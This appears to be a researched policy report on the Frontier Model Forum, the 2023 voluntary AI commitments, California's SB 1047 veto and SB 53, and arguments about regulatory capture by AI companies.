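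The Forum took longer over sharing information, which had been one of its founding purposes. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025, twenty months after the launch. It covers three things:

- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards
- attempts to break into or tamper with models
- new abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or hacking

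In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It gave no numbers and no example of a danger averted, so outsiders have to trust that the exchange was useful. The information-sharing agreement also binds only the member companies. The White House promise included sharing information with governments, for which the companies rely on separate voluntary arrangements with federal agencies.

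By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Many explain how to write and apply a company safety policy, including which abilities to test for, where to set danger thresholds and how to use outside assessors. A May 2025 brief described an emerging consensus among companies on the level of biological ability at which a model "may" need further assessment or stronger safeguards, wording that leaves the decision with each company.

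The Frontier Model Forum's newest project is a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help hackers. An assessor scores how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026, according to its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

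The fund and the information-sharing agreement are the best evidence that the 2023 promises changed something. A company might have red-teamed its next model anyway, but neither the fund nor the agreement existed before, and the founders tied both to their promises. Both are useful, but neither obliges a member to delay a model or spend much money.

### The Forum and legislation

Fortune asked in July 2023 whether the Forum would become the first true AI lobby. The Forum says that it "does not engage in lobbying", although its tax status as a business association would allow it to. In his June 2026 testimony, Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures.

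By mid-2026 the Forum had submitted five public comments, all to federal agencies or the White House, on subjects such as testing standards and the security of AI agents. No title on its publications list refers to SB 1047, SB 53 or any other bill. Its members lobby under their own names. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, took opposite sides on SB 53, so the Forum would have struggled to agree on a position if it had wanted one.

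The Frontier Model Forum supported programmes that "facilitate voluntary pre- and post-deployment evaluations" by government experts in its *FMF Response* (2025), a comment on the Trump administration's plans for AI. Three years after Altman asked the Senate for a new institution, Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing channels for sharing information and advised against "standing up new institutions from scratch".

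This work consistently favours voluntary arrangements, though none of it amounts to lobbying against a bill. The Forum's reports can also become the default standards for any later law, which Wei and colleagues count as a way of influencing policy. Advocates who hoped in 2023 that the companies' own safety body would help pass a binding rule received expert advice on how to write one, but no support for passing it.

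### Which promises became legal duties

In 2023 the Biden administration meant to go further than voluntary commitments. The White House announced in the headline of its July fact sheet that an executive order and bipartisan legislation would follow, and it issued the order in October.

Most of Biden's order gave instructions to federal agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, classifies it as applying mainly to the government. But the order made parts of two voluntary promises mandatory. Developers of models above its computing threshold had to tell the government how they protected their model weights and what their red-team tests had found. Under the July promises, a company could keep its security arrangements private and decide how much of its test results to publish. The order did not stop a company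 from releasing a model that did badly in these tests.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended its testing and reporting requirements, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* explains. The requirements had lasted less than fifteen months. Nobody revoked the voluntary commitments of July 2023, so they remained in place longer than the legal requirements.

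Trump's own order of June 2026 returned to government access but did not require it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* opens by crediting American success partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan has to describe how the company secures unreleased weights and uses outside assessors. A company can still choose weak protections, but it has to disclose that choice. The state can fine a company for breaking its own plan, which fills one of the largest gaps in the 2023 voluntary commitments, their lack of penalties.

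In 2024 California had already enacted SB 942, which requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to put hidden marks in their output and offer a free detection tool, much as the companies had promised. The companies had kept this promise better than the others, which fits Karnofsky's observation that laws are easiest to pass when they require what developers already do. Neither the Biden order nor SB 53 required bounties for people who find flaws or a programme against insider threats.

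The federal government may weaken or override these state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to discourage state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* called the order "legally dubious". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many such laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework*. Congress was still deadlocked in September.

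A promise might also gain legal force without a new statute. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care that their products do no harm. In deciding what counts as reasonable care, a court might consider the precautions that leading companies had publicly promised to take. This would help a victim win compensation, but only after the harm had happened.

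### Drafts for law or a reason to delay it

The record of 2023 mostly supports those who saw the promises as drafts for law. The White House announced its intention to pursue legislation in the same document as the promises, and it issued a binding order within about three months. The promises seem unlikely to have delayed that order. California then wrote parts of them into statute. But the parts that became law mainly require companies to describe their precautions, and nobody turned the promises on testing into a standard that a model must meet before release.

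The 2026 accord fits the other reading better. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters that "this is a start", much as the Biden White House had called its agreement a first step. But Biden was preparing an executive order, whereas Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap. It allows the president and the companies to respond to public alarm about the Hugging Face hack without a law. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* reports that the accord leaves room for federal legislation later, but this does not commit anyone to passing it.

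Even so, the accord may not have delayed legislation, because Congress would probably have passed nothing that autumn anyway. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said agreement in Congress was "elusive" and that technology had overtaken the ideas in the House's last report on AI.

Voluntary promises seem to have served as a draft for regulation when the government wanted rules, and as a substitute for it when the government did not. The advocates who welcomed the promises in July 2023 were therefore relying on the outcome of the next election as well as on the companies. Hubinger's plan had assumed that governments would see company policies working and make them compulsory. The federal government moved in that direction for a little over a year, until a new president reversed course.

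## How the companies acted when SB 1047 would have bound them

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have bound the frontier labs. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February, and the state Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The Assembly passed a heavily amended version on 28 August. The Senate gave final approval a day later by 29 votes to 9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

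### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as models made by retraining one of these for more than $10 million. Kohler and Klaus place the threshold just beyond the flagship models of the day, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.2. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation, so a startup that trained its own models for less would have stayed outside the law.

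The bill dealt only with "critical harm". This covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar gravity. A developer was not responsible for information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

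Its duties followed the life of a model:

- Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and publish a written safety plan. The plan had to describe the tests and the conditions for a shutdown.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the procedure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
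- Every year from 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor, publish the report with secrets removed, and send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. If Meta released a model and thousands of people downloaded it, it would not have to be able to shut down their copies.

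The bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American injury law. In judging whether a company had done so, a court could have compared its safety plan with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so a lab that did much less than its rivals would have had a weak defense.

The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum fines would be $20 million and $60 million. These fines applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages, and could ask a court to order a company to comply before anyone was harmed.

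SB 1047 would have given employees the right to tell the attorney general or the labor commissioner that their company was breaking the safety rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the company was breaking no law. The second part mattered, according to The Markup, because existing law mainly protected people who reported illegal conduct, and much of what worried AI employees was legal.

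### What the legislature took out

The March 2024 version of the bill would have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to review yearly certifications from developers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The division would also have accredited auditors and issued safety guidance. It was the part of the bill closest to the agency that Altman had proposed to the Senate, though it would not have issued licences.

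On 15 August an Assembly committee passed amendments that Wiener had proposed after hearing from Anthropic and others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The amendments abolished the division and gave some of its powers to an existing state agency. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models remained to approve that agency's regulations, and nobody with a financial stake in a regulated company could sit on it.

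The amendments also removed perjury charges for false statements to the state. Startup founders had claimed that the earlier text could send developers to jail for failing to foresee misuse, but Wiener disputed this. Developers would now have to take "reasonable care" to avoid a catastrophe, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause one. The biggest concession was on fines, because the earlier text would have let the state seek large penalties from a company with an inadequate safety plan even if its model had hurt nobody.

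One provision, the requirement for outside audits, got stricter over the summer. An earlier set of amendments, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have started the audits in 2028, but the final bill moved the start to 2026.

### Where Meta, Google, Anthropic and xAI stood

Meta objected early, in a June letter to Wiener from its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman. He wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and discourage the open release of models like Llama. He said Meta shared Wiener's goal of developing the most capable models safely, but complained that "there are no existing benchmarks" for the tests the bill called for, as the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported.

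Meta had promised the White House a year earlier to test its new models for some of the same dangers. That promise is compatible with its complaint, since a company can test for dangers without an agreed standard for passing, but a company that might have to pay damages has more reason to want the standard in advance. The objection about open models also had some merit. Anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining Llama would have taken on a developer's responsibilities, but Meta would still have had to take reasonable care over cheaper changes, including the removal of the model's safeguards.

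Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", in a letter The Markup quoted on 12 August. Meta made a similar complaint, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Microsoft was officially neutral but preferred a national law, one of its lobbyists told The Nation (2024). The Markup noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about whistleblowers in their long letters.

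On 23 July, Anthropic's state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, wrote to the committee's chair that the company did not support the bill as it stood but would if the committee made all the changes Anthropic proposed. With only some of them, it "may or may not" support the bill. Anthropic (2024) wanted to replace what it called pre-harm enforcement with deterrence. The state would require companies to publish safety plans and tell the truth about them, but the companies would decide what the plans contained. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability.

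| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved some powers to another agency |
| Confine enforcement before any harm to missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Confined fines to actual harm or an imminent threat, but let the attorney general seek court orders more widely |
| Make the quality of a company's plan count in judging reasonable care | Did so |
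| Drop criminal penalties and "perjury" | Dropped them |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing for computing and AI models | Dropped them |
| Drop the duty of cloud companies to check who was buying large amounts of computing | Kept it |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Kept it broad |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the limit of 72 hours |

Anthropic argued against early enforcement partly from its own experience. Its leaders had spent months on their responsible scaling policy and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. A state agency with no experience building models could easily have required the wrong precautions.

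But deterrence also has a weakness, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If a model helped to cause $100 billion of damage and its developer was worth $20 billion, the developer would face only a fifth of the cost, and the payments couldn't undo any deaths. Dempsey thought the approach should appeal to sceptics, "who can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", though at their own peril, but that choice would also put everyone else at risk.

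On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had wanted. Anthropic (2024) now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". Amodei considered the most valuable part to be the requirement that companies have a safety plan and be honest about it. Some still had no plan, and nothing prevented the rest from making misleading statements about their tests. He also thought companies like his own could feasibly comply with the bill.

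Advocates had hoped for a statement like that from a lab leader, but its hedges made it easy to overlook. The next day, Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) still listed Anthropic among the opponents. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it wrote of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued" SB 1047.

Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, endorsed the bill on 26 August, posting on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it. He had argued for AI regulation for years, and xAI would have had to comply once it trained a large enough model. He was also suing OpenAI at the time, and Fortune (2024) noted that Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed the bill, advised xAI. It is hard to tell how much each of these influenced his position.

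### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter sent the same day as Amodei's. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, supported the intent behind some provisions, especially the focus on developing frontier models safely, but he mainly argued that Congress and federal agencies should write the rules (OpenAI, 2024).

Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear threats are matters of national security and that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them. If states hired from the same small pool of experts, he said, every agency would be weaker. He also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and make it harder for the United States to lead on global standards, and he feared that engineers and companies would leave California.

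He said the bill's safety plans, its enforcement by the attorney general and its Board of Frontier Models belonged to the federal government. He did not argue that the plans would contain the wrong things, that the tests were impossible or that the audits cost too much. The Assembly committee had passed the August amendments six days earlier, but they apparently did not change his case. The Nation reported that OpenAI had already told Wiener that serious AI risks were a federal matter, so the company did not invent the argument as an excuse once its other complaints were gone.

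Wiener replied within hours. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024) quotes him as saying that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He agreed that Congress should ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would, and pointed out that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. He also argued that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving the state, because it applied to anyone doing business there. He answered the national security objection by citing endorsements of the bill from two former senior defence figures.

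Wiener was nearly right that Kwon's letter criticized no provision of the bill. Kwon did object to having state officials enforce the safety plans, but he said nothing against the duties themselves. Wiener went too far when he took this silence as an acknowledgement that the core duties were "reasonable and implementable", since Kwon could object to who enforced the duties without accepting them.

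Wiener also repeated that the bill asked large labs to do what they had already promised. That is accurate about testing. The labs had also promised the White House to protect unreleased model weights, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, agreed to publish safety plans. But unlike the White House commitments, the bill required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut models down, protected whistleblowers, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and exposed violators to fines. A company could sincerely intend to keep its promises and still object to these additions.

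Wiener cited the promises to show that the labs could live with the bill, while Kwon cited the same promises as part of the federal effort that made a state law unwelcome. Advocates had hoped that a company would look unreasonable if it fought a law that required what it had already promised. OpenAI avoided most of that embarrassment by objecting to a state legislating on the matter rather than to the promise itself.

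### What employees of the labs thought

Two days after OpenAI's letter, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders. Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff and Kokotajlo on its policy staff, and both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop its systems safely. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), they wrote of Altman, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

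They wrote that OpenAI's complaints did not "seem in good faith". In their view, the federal measures Kwon had praised would neither protect whistleblowers nor stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe, and Congress could override California's law if it ever passed something better. They called the warnings of an exodus contrived, and recalled that OpenAI had talked of leaving Europe over the AI Act and then stayed. They wrote that Anthropic had at least named its concerns, asked for changes and then reconsidered, though they disliked some of those changes.

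When they resigned, OpenAI required them to give up the right to criticise it or risk losing shares worth millions of dollars, though it later dropped those terms. They also said that GPT-4 had gone into early use in India in violation of OpenAI's own safety procedures. Kokotajlo told CalMatters, in the article that The Markup published, that the bill would either have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. That seems doubtful, because Kohler and Klaus put GPT-4 below the bill's threshold, and the wider whistleblower protection applied only to a model that might cause a critical harm. The incident is better evidence for his general point that a company under commercial pressure may not follow its own procedures.

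People still working at the companies also supported the bill, which matters because former employees who left in protest are not a neutral sample. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement for it on 9 September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They were a small fraction of the companies' staff, so the statement does not show what most employees thought, but the signatories from OpenAI, Google and Meta were contradicting their employers' public positions.

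### Altman's proposals and the bill compared

Whether OpenAI reversed itself depends on how closely SB 1047 matched what Altman had asked for in May 2023.

| | Altman's proposals to the Senate | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A licence for work above a certain scale, which an agency could withdraw | No licence. A ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which the attorney general could ask a court to enforce |
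| Tests | Specific tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model must pass before release | Tests before release, designed by the developer, with no fixed pass mark |
| Audits | Independent experts examine the models | An outside auditor checks each year whether the developer complies with the law |
| Who pays | Pressure on the few leading companies, with a lighter framework for small ones | Only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to retrain |
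| Liability | Clearer laws would be a good thing | A clearer duty of reasonable care, plus fines and damages |
| Level of government | A new federal agency, with international cooperation | One state |

SB 1047 was milder than Altman's plan on licensing and testing. His proposed agency could have stopped a company by withdrawing its licence, without first persuading a judge, and the bill would have given OpenAI more freedom to choose its own tests. Both plans included similar audits, though Altman had wanted experts to examine the models themselves. The bill also spared small developers, as he had advised. He had been more open to clearer liability than OpenAI's later opposition might suggest, but he never proposed fines or damages like those in the bill.

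OpenAI's case for federal rather than state regulation deserves fair consideration. In his Senate testimony, Altman asked for a national regulator. He never promised to support every AI safety bill, and SB 1047 was neither federal nor a licensing scheme. Because a company sells the same model in every state, the strictest state would in effect set the rules for the whole country, even though nobody outside California elected its legislators. If ten states passed similar bills, a developer might face ten thresholds and ten deadlines for reporting the same incident. Federal officials also know far more about biological weapons than a state agency does, and a national government is better placed to negotiate with other countries. Someone could hold all of these views and still sincerely want strict regulation.

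OpenAI was also already subject to a federal rule, President Biden's executive order, which required developers above the same computing threshold to report their safety tests. Kwon praised the order and wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" it and that it contained voluntary commitments. He conflated the order with the voluntary promises OpenAI had signed in July 2023. The president issued the order, and parts of it were compulsory.

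The rest of the letter weakens the defence. Kwon listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported. One would have given congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to computing and data for research, and the third would have funded education about AI. None would have required OpenAI to test a model or given anyone the power to stop its release. Kwon did not mention licensing, or say that OpenAI would accept the duties in SB 1047 if Congress imposed them. A sentence accepting those duties would have been easy to add and would have answered the charge of hypocrisy.

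The bill also made some allowance for his concerns. It did not apply where federal law preempted it, and it required developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that the federal government might in theory be the best place to deal with national security risks, but worried that congressional action "simply will not occur in the necessary window of time". It estimated that serious misuse might be one to three years away. The Republican Party had also promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, so by August a company that wanted only federal rules had good reason to expect few or none.

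OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which contained milder versions of several measures its chief executive had recommended, and did not ask for a federal equivalent. This did not break a specific promise, but advocates who had taken the testimony as a sign that OpenAI would help pass a binding rule had read too much into it.

### How the two capture theories fared

LeCun, Ng and Andreessen had accused lab leaders of wanting regulation to keep out competitors. If that was the labs' main aim, one would expect established companies to welcome a costly rule and newcomers to resist it. The opposite happened among the leading companies, with Google opposing the bill and Musk, whose company was a year old, supporting it. Fortune listed Ng and LeCun among the bill's critics, alongside Google and OpenAI.

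Meta's opposition is weak evidence about the theory, since Meta gave its best models away and would have lost from any rule that made open release riskier. Google's and OpenAI's opposition is more informative. They mostly sold access to closed models, so they might have won customers if fear of liability had kept Meta from releasing the next Llama, but they still opposed the bill.

The companies may still have wanted regulation that would keep out competitors. SB 1047 was poorly suited to that purpose because it exempted small developers and exposed the largest ones to damages. Established firms might have supported a licence that every developer needed and that shielded them from lawsuits. No legislature offered them one in 2024, so their response to SB 1047 can't rule that out.

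The companies' behavior fit the charge of corrosive capture better. Its supporters had predicted that companies would praise regulation in general but fight any rule that cost them money. Meta and OpenAI both endorsed the bill's purpose but asked lawmakers not to pass it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, thought the real issue was that "liability is alien to tech". The August amendments removed much of what companies had complained about, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill.

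However, the bill may have been bad, so opposing it does not prove capture. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it, though neither ran a frontier lab. People who disagree about the danger of AI will also disagree about whether the public lost anything when the bill failed.

Both theories also tend to treat "the labs" as a single actor, but the companies responded to the bill differently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced much the same competitive pressure. Leaders of all three had signed the extinction statement, and all three companies had published safety plans of the sort the bill required. Yet Anthropic thought the amended bill was probably worth having, while the other two opposed it. Anthropic eventually gave advocates some of the help they had expected in 2023, after they asked much less of the company,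 but OpenAI gave them none.

Anthropic helped the bill, but only after its requests had weakened it, and the harm from those changes is hard to judge. A critic could call this a more polite form of corrosive capture. But the company said publicly what it wanted and why, and it gave its support after getting about half of what it asked for. Wiener, who had the most reason to resent the bargaining, named Anthropic among those he had worked with to "refine and improve" the bill.

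### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of the risks they posed. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous and that the public might get a "false sense of security", while a large model would face strict standards even for the most basic tasks. He thought a law should consider whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting.

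This was an odd ending to the debate, because the bill's opponents had complained for months about its effect on small developers. Its drafters had chosen the $100 million threshold to protect those developers, and a law that followed Newsom's reasoning would probably have reached many more companies. He had a point, since any threshold of this kind goes out of date. But the bill would still have covered the largest models, which were most likely to have new and dangerous abilities first, and a later law could have covered the rest.

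Newsom rejected the argument OpenAI had relied on, writing "I disagree" to anyone who believed that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He said a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

That makes it hard to attribute the veto to OpenAI's letter. The companies may have influenced Newsom in other ways, and his veto message opened with the fact that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he had already warned in May, at a conference on generative AI, that the state could put itself in "a perilous position" if it regulated too much. His own caution, his allies in the technology industry and the companies' lobbying all favored a veto, and the public record does not show how much each mattered.

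In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Newsom promised to keep working on legislation and convened the group of experts whose advice later led to SB 53. In the meantime, Biden's order still required reports to the federal government, and Californians could sue under ordinary injury law after a disaster. The company that built a frontier model still decided whether to test it before release and whether to hold it back after a bad result.

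## Whether the reliance cost advocates support

Relying on lab leaders could have lost advocates support as well as leaving them disappointed. The leaders' calls for regulation may have made it easier to accuse supporters of AI rules of regulatory capture, and that accusation may have turned decision-makers against binding rules. Those decision-makers might have decided differently if advocates had kept their distance from the labs. The claim requires every one of these steps to hold, and the evidence for each is weaker than for the one before.

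It also matters what advocates are supposed to have lost, because the claim that the strategy left them "exposed" when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 could mean several things.

Advocates who had expected OpenAI to help pass a bill lost an ally, which hurt. But the help had never existed, so expecting it didn't lose them any votes in Sacramento. They did lose whatever time they had spent planning around it.

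Advocates who had cited Altman as proof of danger risked losing him as a source. They mostly kept him, because OpenAI argued about which government should act and did not deny the danger. They could also cite other experts. On 7 August 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*.

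Guilt by association is more serious, because people who distrust the labs may also distrust anyone who repeats the labs' warnings. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author sided with supporters of SB 1047, recalled that socialists used to call people like him tech company stooges who talked up AI's dangers to advertise it. He had taken this for a routine insult, but after the fight over the bill he wondered whether it had been "their real barrier to working with us". He thought the bill had helped to remove the barrier by showing that advocates would oppose large technology companies. The socialist magazine Jacobin had covered the fight as "capitalism versus humanity". This is one partisan's impression, but it includes an awkward admission about his own side. It suggests that the association did some damage on the left, and that advocates could repair it.

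### Suspicion of capture in May 2023

Marcus and Hawley raised regulatory capture at the same hearing where Altman asked for licensing, so the charge predates advocates' quoting of him. According to Hendrix, Blumenthal also warned that "rules can enable the big guys to get bigger", though he ended the hearing by praising the witnesses' sincerity. Booker asked about the power of a few companies. Altman replied that only a small number would be able to build the most advanced models, and that this brought "benefits and danger", one benefit being that the government would have fewer developers to watch.

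None of them accused Altman of a plot. Hawley was complaining about federal agencies in general and called their capture "our history for a hundred years". Marcus said he fully agreed with Altman's warning about burdens on small companies, then added capture to the list of dangers. The charge became more personal over the next few months. Econlib's essay used Altman's testimony as its main evidence, and by the end of October LeCun was accusing Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name. The labs' calls for regulation did strengthen the charge, because critics could hardly have said that the labs wanted rules for their own benefit if the labs had kept asking to be left alone.

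Advocates had little to do with most of the lab leaders' calls for regulation. The subcommittee invited Altman, and he would have proposed a licence whether or not the Center for AI Safety approved. The extinction statement is different, because the Center collected the signatures itself. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) introduced the Center as a backer of SB 1047, then immediately named Altman and Amodei among the signatories of its statement. A reader could easily have concluded that both chief executives wanted the bill, although Altman's company had lobbied against it.

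### What opponents of SB 1047 wrote

If the accusation of regulatory capture turned decision-makers against binding rules, we would expect to find it in the reasons they gave. The argument that a rule would burden small companies more than large ones is easy to confuse with the accusation that large companies want the rule for that reason. Altman's call for regulation strengthens only the accusation about motive.

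Andreessen Horowitz might have been expected to accuse the big labs of seeking regulatory capture, since Marc Andreessen had said in 2023 that big companies wanted a government-protected cartel. On 2 August 2024 the firm's chief legal officer sent Wiener a 14-page letter objecting that the bill would reach startups, expose founders to perjury charges, discourage open-source models, help China catch up and unlawfully interfere with trade between states (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). One passage came close to alleging capture. Large companies have "armies of lawyers", the firm wrote, so the paperwork would handicap startups "to the benefit of big tech". But the firm did not accuse big tech of seeking that benefit, or mention that any lab leader had asked for regulation. It also claimed that "nearly every major developer and investor" had concerns about the bill, which is hard to reconcile with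 the idea that the major developers were using it to gain an advantage.

Business groups also wrote to Newsom. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature, said it would duplicate federal work, and worried that small businesses would lose the open-source models that let them compete with larger companies. SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), a letter from technology trade bodies, opened by warning of harm to innovation, California's economy and national security. In another joint letter, NetChoice (2024) and its co-signers said the bill's fundamental problem was that it regulated model development instead of misuse. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that the bill would probably have shut out developers who build on open-source models. He counted Meta among those developers, so he was not describing a scheme to help large companies.

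Members of Congress came closer to the accusation. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, sent to Wiener on 7 August. Without mentioning capture, she wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy, that the bill focused too much on hypothetical dangers, and that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse. She also thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

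On 15 August Lofgren and seven other California Democrats made a similar case to Newsom. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare move. Four days later she and Anna Eshoo wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the state Assembly, and this time they raised regulatory capture. Supporters had repeatedly said that only a few major firms would have to comply. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) answered that this created a "real danger that these firms can influence regulatory processes to protect their power". They also feared that the bill would cement the dominance of large AI companies.

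Lofgren had already opposed the bill for 12 days before making this argument, so it probably was not why she opposed it. When Newsom vetoed the bill, she praised him on other grounds, according to the House Science Committee Democrats, saying that rules should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should write them. She and Eshoo based their suspicion on the exemption for small developers, which Wiener had included to protect competition, and not on anything Altman or Amodei had said. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the exemption was too weak to keep startups out of the law, while Lofgren and Eshoo complained that it would leave only the large firms dealing with the regulator, so no bill could have satisfied both sides, whoever endorsed it.

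Two days after the letter to Rivas, OpenAI quoted Lofgren's first letter in its own letter against the bill, even though Lofgren was worried about the influence of large AI companies.

The capture charge was more common in public argument than in these letters. According to Astral Codex Ten, many opponents called SB 1047 a Trojan horse for the big AI companies, and kept doing so after three of those companies opposed it. The blog relied on anonymous supporters of the bill for much of its account. Kohler and Klaus, who were more detached, listed the opponents' objections as alarmism, competitiveness, harm to open development, intrusion on federal responsibilities and neglect of present problems, but did not mention capture.

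### The governor's reasons

The legislature passed the bill despite the charge, by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and by a similarly wide margin in the Senate. Newsom vetoed it, but nothing in his veto message suggests he thought the labs were behind it. He objected to judging models by size, wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Lofgren had raised the same objections about evidence, but Newsom did not repeat her remark about the power of large firms.

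Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, did not believe Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047, because he knew of nobody who opposed the bill for being too lenient on small models. He suspected that donors had influenced Newsom, especially Ron Conway, a technology investor who had helped organise the industry against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and had given $200,000 to help defeat it. Conway apparently lobbied against the bill, though Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand why. If Alexander's suspicion is right, the capture charge mattered even less, because Newsom was doing technology investors a favour rather than reacting against technology companies' influence.

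A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. If he feared regulatory capture, he should have been warier of that bill than of SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed. The comparison is rough. SB 53 required much less of companies, which probably explains most of the difference in outcome, but Anthropic's support evidently did not stop him from signing it.

The charge may have affected what advocates were willing to ask for. In their August 2024 letter supporting SB 1047, Bengio and colleagues presented it as an advantage that the bill had no licensing regime and did not make companies get an agency's permission before training a model. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing requirement fifteen months earlier. LeCun's and Ng's attacks on licensing may have contributed to that change, though a licensing requirement would have been hard to pass in California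 anyway.

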